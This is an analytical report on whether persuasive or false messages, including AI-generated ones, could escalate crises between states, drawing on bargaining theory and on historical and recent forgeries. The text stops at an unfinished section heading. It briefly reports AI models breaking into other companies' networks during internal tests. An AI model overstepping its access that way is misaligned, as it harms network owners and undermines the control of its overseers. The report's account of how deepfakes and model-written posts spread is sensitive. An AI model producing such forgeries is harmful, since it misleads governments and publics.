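# Could language models escalate crises between states through persuasive messaging alone?

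## How a message could lead to war

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text how to write, translate and converse. A diplomat can use one to draft a protest note. A forger can use one to write a fake presidential speech, and related systems to imitate the president's voice and face. Such messages might push governments towards war even if no AI system controls a weapon. They might also help to calm a dispute.

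A crisis here means a confrontation between states in which leaders see a serious chance of war and have little time to decide. Escalation is a step by either side that makes a conflict more violent, wider or harder to stop, such as an air strike, the entry of an ally or an ultimatum that a leader cannot easily withdraw. On the message-only route to escalation, the AI system does nothing but produce or alter communications, and people make every decision and take every military action.

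That definition excludes much of what AI already does in war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that the Pentagon relied on a program called the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons during the US air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Such software takes part in the use of force. The definition also excludes hacking. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, describes incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. A model that broke into a military network would be dangerous, but it would not need to persuade anyone. A report that a chatbot writes and an officer reads does count as a message, even if nobody meant it to deceive.

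### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Even the winner of a war loses something, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree to it without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops them from doing so. It starts with an example in which two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

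The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize, perhaps a province, with a value of 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, as shares of the prize. A then expects *p* − *c*A from war and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B. Both prefer peace under any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B, which is called the bargaining range. If A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

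Fearon needs only mild assumptions to show that there is a settlement both sides would prefer to war. There must be a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows what it is. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the prize must be divisible. He doubts that many prizes are indivisible, because states can usually add money or link one issue to another.

Now suppose that B's leaders hear a recording in which A's generals seem to admit that half their tanks do not run. B's leaders cut their estimate of A's chances from 0.6 to 0.35. They now expect 0.55 from a war and will refuse any split that leaves A with more than 0.45. A's leaders know that the tanks run, and they still hold out for at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both. Deals become impossible once B puts A's chances below 0.4, because the two sides' estimates then differ by more than 0.2, their combined losses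 from fighting. In general, a difference in beliefs rules out every deal only when it exceeds those combined losses. Between nuclear powers the losses would be enormous, so a message would have to change beliefs a great deal. But if each side expects to lose only 0.02 in a quick operation, a gap of 0.05 is enough.

If the recording had instead exaggerated A's strength, so that B's leaders put A's chances of winning at 0.8, they would have accepted any split that gave A up to 0.9. The range of acceptable splits would have grown, at B's expense. In this simple model, the dangerous falsehoods about strength are those that make a government overestimate its own chances of winning.

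War can also come while the range is still open, because neither side knows exactly where it ends. In another of Fearon's models, A seizes a share of the prize and B either accepts the loss or fights. If A knew B's limit, it would take 0.7 and B would accept. But suppose A knows only that B's costs of fighting lie between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. A share of 0.6 is then safe. A larger share gives A more if B accepts it, and with these numbers A's best choice is 0.65, which carries a one-in-four risk of war. If a message has roused B's public, so that B's costs now lie between 0 and 0.1, and A has not noticed, taking 0.65 carries a one-in-two risk.

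In Fearon's model, each side's cost of war is relative to the value of what is in dispute. An inflammatory message that makes the public care more about a province, as the edited Ems dispatch made the French care more about national honour in 1870, therefore lowers the relative cost of war. This alone can shrink the bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to war, almost to nothing, but it cannot eliminate the range while both sides still count war as a loss. That would require people who want the fight itself, perhaps for revenge, and Fearon's model leaves them out.

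### When promises are not enough

Two governments may agree about who would win and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. No higher authority can enforce treaties between states, so a state that expects its rival to break a treaty may prefer to fight now.

Messages about an imminent attack can add to this distrust. In the example above, suppose the two sides have agreed to a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and striking first raises a side's chance of victory by 0.05. If B strikes first, it expects 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is worse than the 0.4 it has in peace. If B waits and A attacks, B expects only 0.25. B's leaders therefore do best to wait unless they think the probability of an attack is above one in three. A forged invasion order could raise their estimate above that threshold, even though a settlement that both sides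 prefer to war still exists. A larger first-strike advantage lowers the threshold.

A message that frightens a government can be as dangerous as one that flatters it, but only where striking first gives an advantage. A state that can survive a first strike and still retaliate, as nuclear powers with submarines can, has much less reason to rush into an attack when alarmed.

### Misperception

The leaders in Fearon's models reason well from what they know. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described ways in which real leaders reason badly. A misperception is a mistaken belief about another state's intentions, strength or actions. Jervis contrasted two accounts of how such beliefs cause war. In the spiral model, a government mistakes a frightened rival for an aggressive one and threatens it, which makes the rival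 more frightened and more hostile. In the deterrence model, a government mistakes an aggressive rival for a reasonable one and makes concessions, and the rival asks for more. In both models, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government wrongly expects its policy to win compliance.

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and criticizes Jervis for never spelling out its parts. The parts matter in practice because a false message that starts a spiral needs to work only once. Each side's reaction then gives the other real evidence of hostility. Exposing the forgery would not reverse the troop movements both sides had made in the meantime.

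Threats can fail for a related reason. Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that a threat's effect depends on how much harm the other side thinks it would suffer and how likely it thinks that harm is, so deterrence can fail if the two governments hold different beliefs about either. A message that leads one government to think a warning is a bluff could therefore weaken deterrence without mentioning armies.

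Jervis also held that people fit new evidence to the theory they already have, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Officials will therefore put up little resistance to a forged message that agrees with what they already suspect, but it will also move their estimates only a little. They are more likely to question a forgery that would move their estimates a long way, because it contradicts what they believe. A false message probably has the best chance of working when officials already lean towards action and want only a last piece of confirmation.

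### Cheap talk and costly signals

If the trouble is a false belief, the two governments could try talking. In Fearon's model, before A moves, B can announce which interests it would fight for. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, it doesn't change what A does. Suppose A did take less after hearing a firm statement. Then B would make that statement whether or not it meant to fight, and A, knowing this, would learn nothing from it. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk.

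On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but the warning had little effect on German leaders, who expected Russia to talk that way in any case. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Japan had the opposite difficulty in 1904. Its chief of staff thought the odds of beating Russia were about even, while the Russians were almost certain they would win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100 percent. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. Fearon observes that they could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

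A costly signal is a statement or act that carries information because its consequences would deter a bluffer. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad, and making a public commitment that would hurt the leader at home if it proved false. Many costly signals are convincing because they create a real risk of war, which a government may accept to show that it means what it says.

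In Fearon's account, a persuasive text is weak evidence of intent, because any government can have an eloquent threat or a moving assurance written for it, whatever it plans to do. Language models have made this very easy. A foreign ministry that reasoned as Fearon's leaders do would give a well-argued note about the same weight as a clumsy one, and would look instead at the other side's actions, such as what it had done with its ships.

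Fearon allows, however, that costless talk can affect bargaining in some settings, and that states that deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation worth protecting. For example, an ambassador who has been honest for ten years risks that reputation by lying.

Forgery is a more troubling way around Fearon's argument. In that argument, leaders ignore a rival government's public announcements because the rival has an obvious motive to exaggerate. A forged document can pose as something the rival never wanted anyone to read, such as an intercepted call or a leaked order. Officials trust such material because its supposed author was not addressing them, and a good fake gains the same trust. Suppose a fake transcript shows state A's generals saying that their tanks are broken. A's denial is cheap talk, because B's leaders know that A would deny the conversation whether or not it took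 place. To prove that the tanks work, A may have to open its depots to inspectors, which would expose military secrets, or put the tanks on the road, which looks like mobilisation.

### Five links in the chain

A message can escalate a crisis only if several things happen in order. It has to reach someone influential, and that person has to believe it. The belief has to change an estimate (who would win, what the other side intends) or a preference (how much the stakes are worth). Someone has to act on the belief before anyone checks whether the message is true. Then the other side has to respond, since a crisis usually stops escalating when one side's action goes unanswered.

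Much of this chain occurred in a real case in 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that a false report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship before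 officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

The false message reached the right people, who believed it and began to act. Checks exposed the error after the aircraft had launched but before the boarding. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war", which goes further than the reported facts. China never had to decide how to respond, and a boarding at sea can end in a diplomatic protest. The case is still the best evidence that a false message can be believed and acted on inside a well-equipped military. Nobody had to forge the message, and language models are known to produce false information. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists this flaw among the weaknesses that could destabilise bargaining between states.

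Nobody has measured how often each link holds, but invented numbers can show how such a chain behaves. Each figure in the middle column is the chance that a link holds if all the earlier ones have held, so the figures can be multiplied.

| Link | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The message reaches someone who matters | 0.5 | 50% |
| That person believes it | 0.2 | 10% |
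| The belief changes an estimate or a preference | 0.3 | 3% |
| Someone acts before anyone checks | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| The other side responds | 0.3 | 0.18% |

Each attempt would have about a 1 in 550 chance of leading to an exchange of hostile steps. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such exchange is 1 − 0.9982¹⁰⁰, or about 16.5%. Most such exchanges stop well short of war.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. Doubling all five figures raises the chance over 100 attempts above 99%, while halving them lowers it to about 0.6%. Any single probability for this route to war therefore mostly reflects the assumptions of the person offering it. The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. A rule that halved the chance of action before a check would halve the risk per attempt, as would a method that halved the number of believable fakes. A military can impose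 the rule on its own officers without the forger's cooperation.

The 16.5% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. A hundred accounts posting the same forged video are closer to one attempt. If all 100 attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would stay at 0.18%. If no two could succeed together, it would reach 18%. Any other pattern with the same chance per attempt falls between those limits.

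The chance that an attempt leads to war also varies. Tension makes several steps more likely at once, because officials expect the worst, read more raw reports and have less time to check them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information, which would weaken their ability to check it when checking matters most. Weak procedures have a similar effect. Schuler notes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so an error that one office misses suggests that other offices could miss errors too.

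Officials who discover they have been fooled look harder at later messages, including true ones, so a second fake should be less likely to succeed. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that US officials already find the information environment much less transparent than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse. A government that has learned to doubt every recording may dismiss a genuine warning as well as a forged invasion order.

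## Edited, leaked and false messages before past wars

Between 1870 and 1964, seven messages caused so much anger or alarm that historians still discuss whether they started a war or could have. War followed five of them. Four of the seven were genuine, one was a genuine report that a minister had shortened, one was a rumour, and one came from sailors who misread their instruments. None was an enemy's forgery. People remember these seven because of the uproar, so they can't be used to estimate how often messages lead to war. But governments have since opened many of their files, and historians can often tell who believed a message, who could have checked it and what the leaders already wanted.

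### The Ems dispatch, 1870

In 1870 Spain needed a king, and its government offered the throne to Prince Leopold, from the Catholic branch of Prussia's royal family. France objected because a Prussian prince in Madrid would force it to guard its southern border in any war with Prussia. On 6 July the French foreign minister, the Duke of Gramont, told parliament that if Prussia and Spain did not give way, France would do its duty "without hesitation or weakness". The historian Wetzel, in *Anatomie einer Entscheidung*, argues that this speech made private diplomacy almost useless. Leopold's father withdrew his son's name on 12 July. Gramont then also asked King Wilhelm I of Prussia to promise never to approve such a candidacy again.

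The French ambassador, Count Benedetti, put this demand to the king on 13 July on the promenade at Ems, a spa town where Wilhelm was staying. Heinrich Abeken, an official travelling with the king, reported the conversation by telegram to Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's prime minister and foreign minister, in Berlin. The telegram left at 3:10 p.m., in code and marked urgent.

*Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* prints the original report beside the statement Bismarck gave to the press. In the report, the king refuses the promise, "the last time somewhat severely", and explains that nobody can bind himself for ever. He tells Benedetti that he is still waiting for news from Leopold's father. When the news arrives, the king decides, on the advice of Abeken and a minister, not to see Benedetti again. He sends an adjutant, an officer of his staff, to tell Benedetti that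 the prince's letter confirms what Benedetti has already heard from Paris, and that the king has nothing further to say. The king lets Bismarck decide whether to inform the embassies and the press.

Bismarck cut Abeken's report from about 250 words to about 105, in English translation. In his version, Spain had officially told France of the withdrawal, the French ambassador had then demanded the promise, and the king "thereupon refused to receive the French envoy again" and sent an adjutant to tell him that he had nothing further to say. Bismarck left out the king's explanation and the prince's letter. In Abeken's report the king has nothing to add because the letter has settled the matter, but in Bismarck's version he seems to be snubbing the ambassador.

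Bismarck added a statement to Abeken's telegram, although he wrote in his memoirs (reproduced in English by German History in Documents and Images) that he had only struck out words, "without adding or altering". His version opens with a statement that Spain had officially informed France, which is not in Abeken's telegram. This opening made the French demand look like bullying, since France had already got its way, and it probably angered German readers more than French ones.

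According to his memoirs, Bismarck edited the telegram at dinner with the war minister, Roon, and the chief of the general staff, Moltke. He first asked Moltke whether the army was ready, and Moltke saw no advantage in waiting. When Bismarck read out the short version, Moltke said that it had sounded like a parley before and now sounded like "a flourish in answer to a challenge". Bismarck told them that the text would reach Paris before midnight and enrage the French, and that Prussia needed to be "the party attacked". He attributed the effect to the form, because the original read like part of a negotiation that would continue in Berlin, while the short version read like its end. Some of this may be boasting, as Wetzel thinks that Bismarck had not planned the war and claimed credit for it once it had become a national legend.

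The Ems dispatch was not a forgery, though people often call it one, as the German socialist leader Wilhelm Liebknecht did in the 1890s. The king had authorised publication, Bismarck issued the statement openly through official channels, and the events in it took place. Software that looks for fake recordings or false sentences would find almost nothing wrong with such a text. A language model asked to shorten a long cable could produce a similar text without any bad intent, by leaving out the sentence that explained the others.

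#### From the telegram to the declaration of war

Bismarck sent the statement to the newspapers and to Prussia's embassies that evening. Lord Lyons, Britain's ambassador in Paris, described its effect there in a report of 14 July. The foreign secretary, Earl Granville, read the report to the House of Lords two weeks later, and it is preserved in Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. Lyons wrote that hopes of peace had grown during the night of 13 July and that influential French ministers were using milder language, "but in the morning all was changed." The French chargé d'affaires in Berlin had telegraphed the contents of an article in the *North German Gazette*.

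Granville thought that each nation felt insulted, the Germans through their king and the French through their emperor's representative. The French news agency Havas made things worse in Paris by leaving the German word *Adjutant* untranslated. In French, an *adjutant* is a non-commissioned officer, so newspaper readers could believe that the king had sent a sergeant to dismiss an ambassador.

Checking the story with Benedetti would have taken a few hours. Bismarck had received and deciphered Abeken's telegram by the end of dinner, and Benedetti was still at Ems, with a telegraph office nearby. His reports to Paris described no insult, and he took polite leave of the king at Ems station on 14 July. When opposition deputies asked on 15 July to see the telegrams before voting money for the war, the majority refused.

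The French ministers hesitated. According to *Glory & Defeat Week 1*, an article by Real Time History, which made a documentary series on the war, they agreed to a conference on 14 July, and then Empress Eugénie and the war minister pressed for mobilisation. At 2 p.m. on 15 July the government announced war to the chambers. The Spectator, a London weekly, wrote that Paris had "gone mad with patriotic pride" and called the affront to Benedetti a pretext. The formal declaration left Paris on the evening of 17 July, as Granville told the Lords the next day (Hansard), and reached the Prussian government on 19 July. The French government decided on war less than two days after the telegram, and the war formally began four days after that decision.

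#### Would there have been a war anyway?

Granville told the Lords that nobody could say whether peace would have held without the incident. The Earl of Malmesbury, a former foreign secretary, answered that it had "very little to do with the subsequent results", because both nations had meant to fight some day. Good evidence supports his view. *The Origins of the Franco-German War* quotes Gramont already threatening "war forthwith" on 12 July, a day before the telegram, if the king would not advise Leopold to withdraw. Wawro (2003) argues in *Causes of the Franco-Prussian War* that the French emperor, Napoleon III, had come to see war as a way out of his troubles at home. In a plebiscite in May, 1.5 million people had voted against him, and so had a fifth of the army. The Austrian ambassador had reported in March that all three main French parties regarded war as almost a settled fact.

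Wawro thinks Bismarck wanted war too, because southern Germany was drifting away from Prussia. Historians still disagree. Radax (2011), in *Die Kraft des Taktischen*, describes a long quarrel between Josef Becker, who holds that Bismarck engineered the war, and Eberhard Kolb and Wetzel, who think he supported Leopold's candidacy to restrain France without fighting. Radax argues that mistakes on both sides mattered more than long-term plans. When Leopold withdrew, Bismarck's scheme had failed, and he faced a public humiliation he would do almost anything to avoid.

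Both governments also had ways to step back. On 13 July the Russian ambassador in London suggested that the great powers jointly recognise Leopold's withdrawal as a sufficient settlement. According to Hansard, a member of the House of Commons brought up this proposal in August. Britain proposed that France drop its demand and that the king tell Paris he consented to the withdrawal. The king was willing, but Bismarck refused on his behalf, and the French government also refused. Correcting the newspaper story would not have changed Bismarck's answer, since he knew what had happened at Ems.

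Bismarck's statement probably ended the French ministers' wavering on a particular morning. It probably also helped make France look like the attacker to Germans, which encouraged the southern German states to fight on Prussia's side. A garbled message may have done more to start the crisis. In June the chief Spanish negotiator telegraphed Madrid that he would be back around 26 June, but the German legation there decoded the date as 9 July. According to Wetzel, Spain's parliament could not stay in session until July, so it adjourned without electing Leopold. By the start of July the secret was out. If the date had been decoded correctly, France might have learned of the plan only after Spain had a new king.

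### A stolen letter and an imaginary air raid

In December 1897 Spain's envoy in Washington, Enrique Dupuy de Lôme, wrote to a friend in Havana that President William McKinley was weak and sought the crowd's admiration, and that Spain should take up trade talks with the United States, even if only for effect. Spain was then fighting a rebellion in Cuba, and a rebel sympathiser stole the letter. The *New York Journal* printed it on 9 February 1898, calling it the worst insult in American history. A State Department official confirmed in about a day that the letter was real by showing it to de Lôme, who admitted writing it. He had already offered his resignation, and Spain apologised.

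The quarrel was dying down when the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February, killing about 260 men. War began in April, after weeks of furious newspaper coverage. The historian John Offner, in *An Unwanted War* (1992), traces it to irreconcilable demands, since Spain would not give up Cuba and the rebels would not accept anything short of independence. On that account, the war would have come without the letter. The remark about trade talks probably mattered more than the insult. It was evidence in the envoy's own hand that Spain might negotiate in bad faith, and it made American officials slower to believe Spain's later offers.

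On 3 August 1914 Germany's ambassador in Paris delivered a declaration of war that falsely accused French airmen of bombing the railway near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg. German newspapers had carried the Nuremberg story the day before. Prussia's envoy in Munich had telegraphed Berlin that the Bavarian military could not confirm it. People had seen unknown aircraft, apparently civilian, but nobody had established that any was French or had dropped a bomb. The Foreign Office did not tell the public this, and the accusation stayed in the declaration. In 1916 the Nuremberg authorities admitted that no bombs had fallen. The ambassador later said that his instructions had arrived so garbled that he could read only parts, mainly those about aircraft.

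Almost no historians think the rumour changed the outcome. Germany had declared war on Russia on 1 August, after telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar failed to stop either side's preparations, and its war plan required it to defeat France first. On 2 August it had demanded passage for its army through Belgium. The rumour helped the government tell Germans, including a large socialist party that opposed wars of conquest, that France had attacked them, as Bismarck had wanted to do in 1870.

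### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram through his embassy in Washington to the German envoy in Mexico. German submarines were about to start sinking merchant ships without warning, and Zimmermann feared that this would bring the United States into the war. If it did, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money and support for regaining Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

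British codebreakers intercepted the telegram and read part of it within a day. They withheld it for weeks, partly because they had found it by spying on cables that carried American diplomatic traffic. To hide this, they obtained a second copy in Mexico, then gave the text to the Americans in late February. Newspapers published it on 1 March.

Many Americans took the Zimmermann telegram for a British forgery, a reasonable suspicion since Britain badly wanted the United States in the war. The State Department had by then obtained from Western Union, the telegraph company, a copy of the coded message that the German embassy had forwarded to Mexico. An American diplomat in London decoded it with a German code book that the British lent him. These checks took several days and persuaded the government, but they depended partly on British help, so sceptics could still object. On 3 March Zimmermann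 said that the telegram was genuine. His admission was hard to doubt because it hurt his own country, whereas he would have had reason to deny the telegram whether or not it was genuine.

President Woodrow Wilson had broken off relations with Germany over its submarine campaign on 3 February, before he knew about the telegram. In mid-March submarines sank three American ships within a few days, and Congress declared war on 6 April. Barbara Tuchman's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (1958) argues that the message did much to turn Americans in the Midwest and West, who had cared little about Europe, towards war. Thomas Boghardt's 2012 book of the same title finds a much smaller effect on public opinion and on Congress. Both accounts are compatible with the view that the submarines would have brought the United States into the war sooner or later, and that the telegram at most brought the date forward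 and reduced opposition.

### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* off the coast of Vietnam. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. In darkness and bad weather, the crews relied on radar and sonar, and they fired for hours at boats that were almost certainly not there.

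Early in the afternoon, Washington time, the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts. He advised a "complete evaluation before any further action". President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes on television about ten hours later, shortly before midnight. It would have taken a day or two to search for wreckage in daylight, interview the crews and reread the intercepted North Vietnamese messages.

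Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the admiral in charge of the Pacific to confirm the attack, and the admiral did. Intercepted radio traffic also seemed to settle the matter. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, examined that traffic in an internal study released by the agency in 2005. He found that analysts had mistaken messages about the aftermath of the fight on 2 August for evidence of a new one, and had left most of the contrary intercepts out of their reports. The reports therefore seemed to support the ships' mistaken account independently, but they were wrong too. In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, officials went back to the underlying material in time.

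On 7 August Congress authorised Johnson to use force in South-East Asia, by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. His staff had drafted a similar resolution months earlier. Edwin Moïse, in *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (1996), concludes that the second attack never happened and that those who reported it were honestly mistaken. Fredrik Logevall, in *Choosing War* (1999), argues that Johnson had real alternatives and chose to escalate.

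The timing fits Logevall's account. The air strikes of August 1964 lasted one day, and sustained bombing began only in March 1965, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later compared incidents like Pleiku to streetcars, because another would always come along. Without the report of 4 August, Johnson would probably still have escalated, but he might have had to ask Congress for authority at a calmer moment, with more time for questions.

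### Two uproars that led to no war

At the end of 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, a British colonial official, led about 500 armed men into the Transvaal, a small republic in southern Africa, hoping to start a revolt. Boer forces captured them within days. On 3 January 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany sent a telegram congratulating the republic's president, Paul Kruger, on restoring peace without calling on friendly powers for help. The British took this to mean that Germany would have sent help.

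Nobody needed to authenticate the message, because the Kaiser had sent it openly. British newspapers denounced it furiously, crowds broke the windows of German shops in London, and the British navy prepared a special squadron. The Kaiser had privately proposed more drastic steps, including sending troops, and his ministers had suggested the telegram as a safer outlet. His grandmother, Queen Victoria, sent him a rebuke, and he replied that he had meant no offence to Britain. The British government had already disowned the raid and did not want to fight Germany over a telegram. Germany could not have moved an army to southern Africa past the British navy.

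In October 1908 the *Daily Telegraph*, a London newspaper, published an interview in which the Kaiser said that the English were as mad as March hares. He said he was their friend although most Germans were not, and claimed to have sent Queen Victoria a plan for defeating the Boers in the war of 1899 to 1902. The interview offended the British, the French, the Russians and the Japanese.

Before the interview was printed, the Kaiser sent the text for approval to his chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, who by his own account passed it on unread. Foreign Office officials corrected a few factual details and returned it without asking whether it should be published. It came out three weeks after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, during a diplomatic crisis in Europe, but it did not bring any country closer to war. The anger was loudest in Germany, where every party in parliament criticised the Kaiser,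 and he promised to be more careful.

### Causes or occasions

Public anger alone does not explain why the 1898 crisis led to war and the 1896 crisis did not, since Spain apologised to the United States within days and Germany did not apologise to Britain. The difference lay in the disputes that already existed between the governments. The United States wanted to end the war in Cuba, while Britain and Germany had no quarrel that either thought worth a war.

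How leaders treated corrections also suggests that the messages were often occasions for war rather than causes of it. Someone who attacks because of a report should want to know whether it is true. In 1870 the French chamber refused to look at the telegrams. In 1914 the German Foreign Office already had the correction but kept the accusation. The American case in 1964 is less clear, because officials did ask for confirmation, though they stopped once they had the answer they expected.

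This argument has two limits. First, signs that a government was willing to fight are easy to find after a war, but they would also be easy to find in many crises that ended peacefully. If Britain and Germany had gone to war in 1896, historians would now quote the Kaiser's talk of sending troops as proof that he had wanted war. Second, delaying a war can prevent it. Malmesbury was sure that France and Prussia would have fought "some day or other", but Napoleon III was gravely ill in 1870 and died in January 1873. His successors might have needed a victory less, or had less reason to think they could win one.

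The seven messages affected when a war began, which side looked like the attacker, who joined in and what a parliament would approve, but none of them led two governments that both wanted peace into a war. The Ems statement came closest to causing a war, and it worked on a French cabinet that had not quite made up its mind. Governments determined to fight have seldom had trouble finding an insult or an incident, so fakes that are easier to make and more convincing would add little to what those governments can already do. A divided cabinet is more vulnerable. On 14 July 1870, the ministers in Paris had to deal with one provocative text on the day they were deciding. Someone using language models to sway such a cabinet could have dozens ready for the same morning.

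## Fabricated public statements in recent crises

None of the seven messages that caused uproars between 1870 and 1964 was forged by an enemy. Since 2016, forged statements attributed to presidents, ministers and generals have repeatedly appeared in crises, and a growing number of them are made with AI.

Such a fake usually starts with an anonymous or hacked account. Sympathetic accounts repeat it, and news outlets may pick it up. Eventually somebody notices that it is false, the supposed speaker denies it, and other governments decide whether to react. Language models can write a script for a fake president, a false article that quotes him, hundreds of differently worded posts that spread it, and translations for readers abroad. Separate audio and video generators usually produce the deepfake, which is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or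 do something they did not. Investigators can often show that a recording is synthetic, but they can seldom tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Nobody knows how many of the scripts and posts in the cases below came from a language model.

### Two forgeries that needed no AI

On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an article in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. The article named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had resigned seven months earlier. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, wrote on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that Ya'alon had never said this.

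A Pakistani minister issued a nuclear warning because of an article that anyone could have disproved by looking up who held the office. Nothing suggests that Pakistan changed the readiness of its forces, and the two countries had no territorial dispute. Israel answered with a correction, which ended the matter.

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, Qatar's state news agency reported that the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had praised Iran and Hamas and doubted that President Donald Trump would last long in office. Qatar's government said within hours that hackers had broken into the agency and invented the quotations. Television channels based in the United Arab Emirates kept reporting them. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace and ports to it. Saudi Arabia also shut Qatar's only land border. The blockade lasted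 until January 2021.

The four governments had known of Qatar's denial for twelve days when the blockade began. Three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors for eight months in 2014 over Qatar's support for Islamist movements and over its broadcaster, Al Jazeera. In July 2017 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hacking, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, the Emirates punished Qatar for quotations they knew were false. The forgery probably affected the date of the blockade and gave the public a reason for it, much as the Ems statement did for France's declaration of war in 1870.

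### Zelensky's surrender, 2022

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a video on the website of the television station Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The hackers also ran the message in the station's news ticker, and the video spread on Telegram and Russian social media. The head looked too big for the body, which hardly moved, and the voice sounded wrong to Ukrainians. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video. Zelensky answered the same day with a video of his own, and Facebook's owner, Meta, took copies down.

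No unit is reported to have surrendered in response to the fake Zelensky video. Better technology would have fixed its clumsy head and voice, but soldiers take orders from their commanders, not from a television website, and Zelensky was speaking to the country on video every day.

In June 2023, hacked radio and television stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin said the same day that the address was false, and no mobilisation followed.

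Forgeries continued in August 2026, when pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, summarised in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That figure is tiny in a country of tens of millions, and a view does not mean that anyone believed the video. The more lasting effect may be that voters trust the two lawmakers' real statements a little less.

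### A false order to attack China, 2024

In April 2024, a slideshow of Chinese ships and Philippine coast guard vessels appeared on YouTube with a voice that sounded like Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The voice described orders for soldiers to retaliate against China if necessary. It also called the previous president's informal agreement with China treason.

Zagrusvon (2025), in *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, estimated how long the government took to deny the voice-cloned recording. YouTube had shut the channel and the original was gone, so Zagrusvon used another company's viewing statistics, the titles of the channel's videos and a report of a copy on TikTok to date the release to between 8 p.m. on 19 April and 8 p.m. on 20 April. The president's communications office issued its first warning at 8:31 p.m. on 23 April, 72.5 to 96.5 hours after the release. A national newspaper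 carried the warning about two hours later, so nearly all the delay came before the government spoke. Zagrusvon found no sign that any platform had put a warning label on the recording.

The fake recording came out around the start of Balikatan, an annual exercise of American and Philippine forces that began on 22 April. A Chinese officer who believed the recording could have mistaken the gathering troops for preparations to carry out the order. But the two governments had announced the exercise in advance, and Chinese ships near the disputed reefs could watch what Philippine vessels did. No public record links the recording to any Chinese order or ship movement. On 30 April the Chinese coast guard fired water cannon at Philippine vessels at Scarborough Shoal, as it had done several times in the months before. The official decisions that followed the recording were domestic. In the Philippines,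 police opened an investigation and a member of Congress suggested treating deepfakes as terrorism.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

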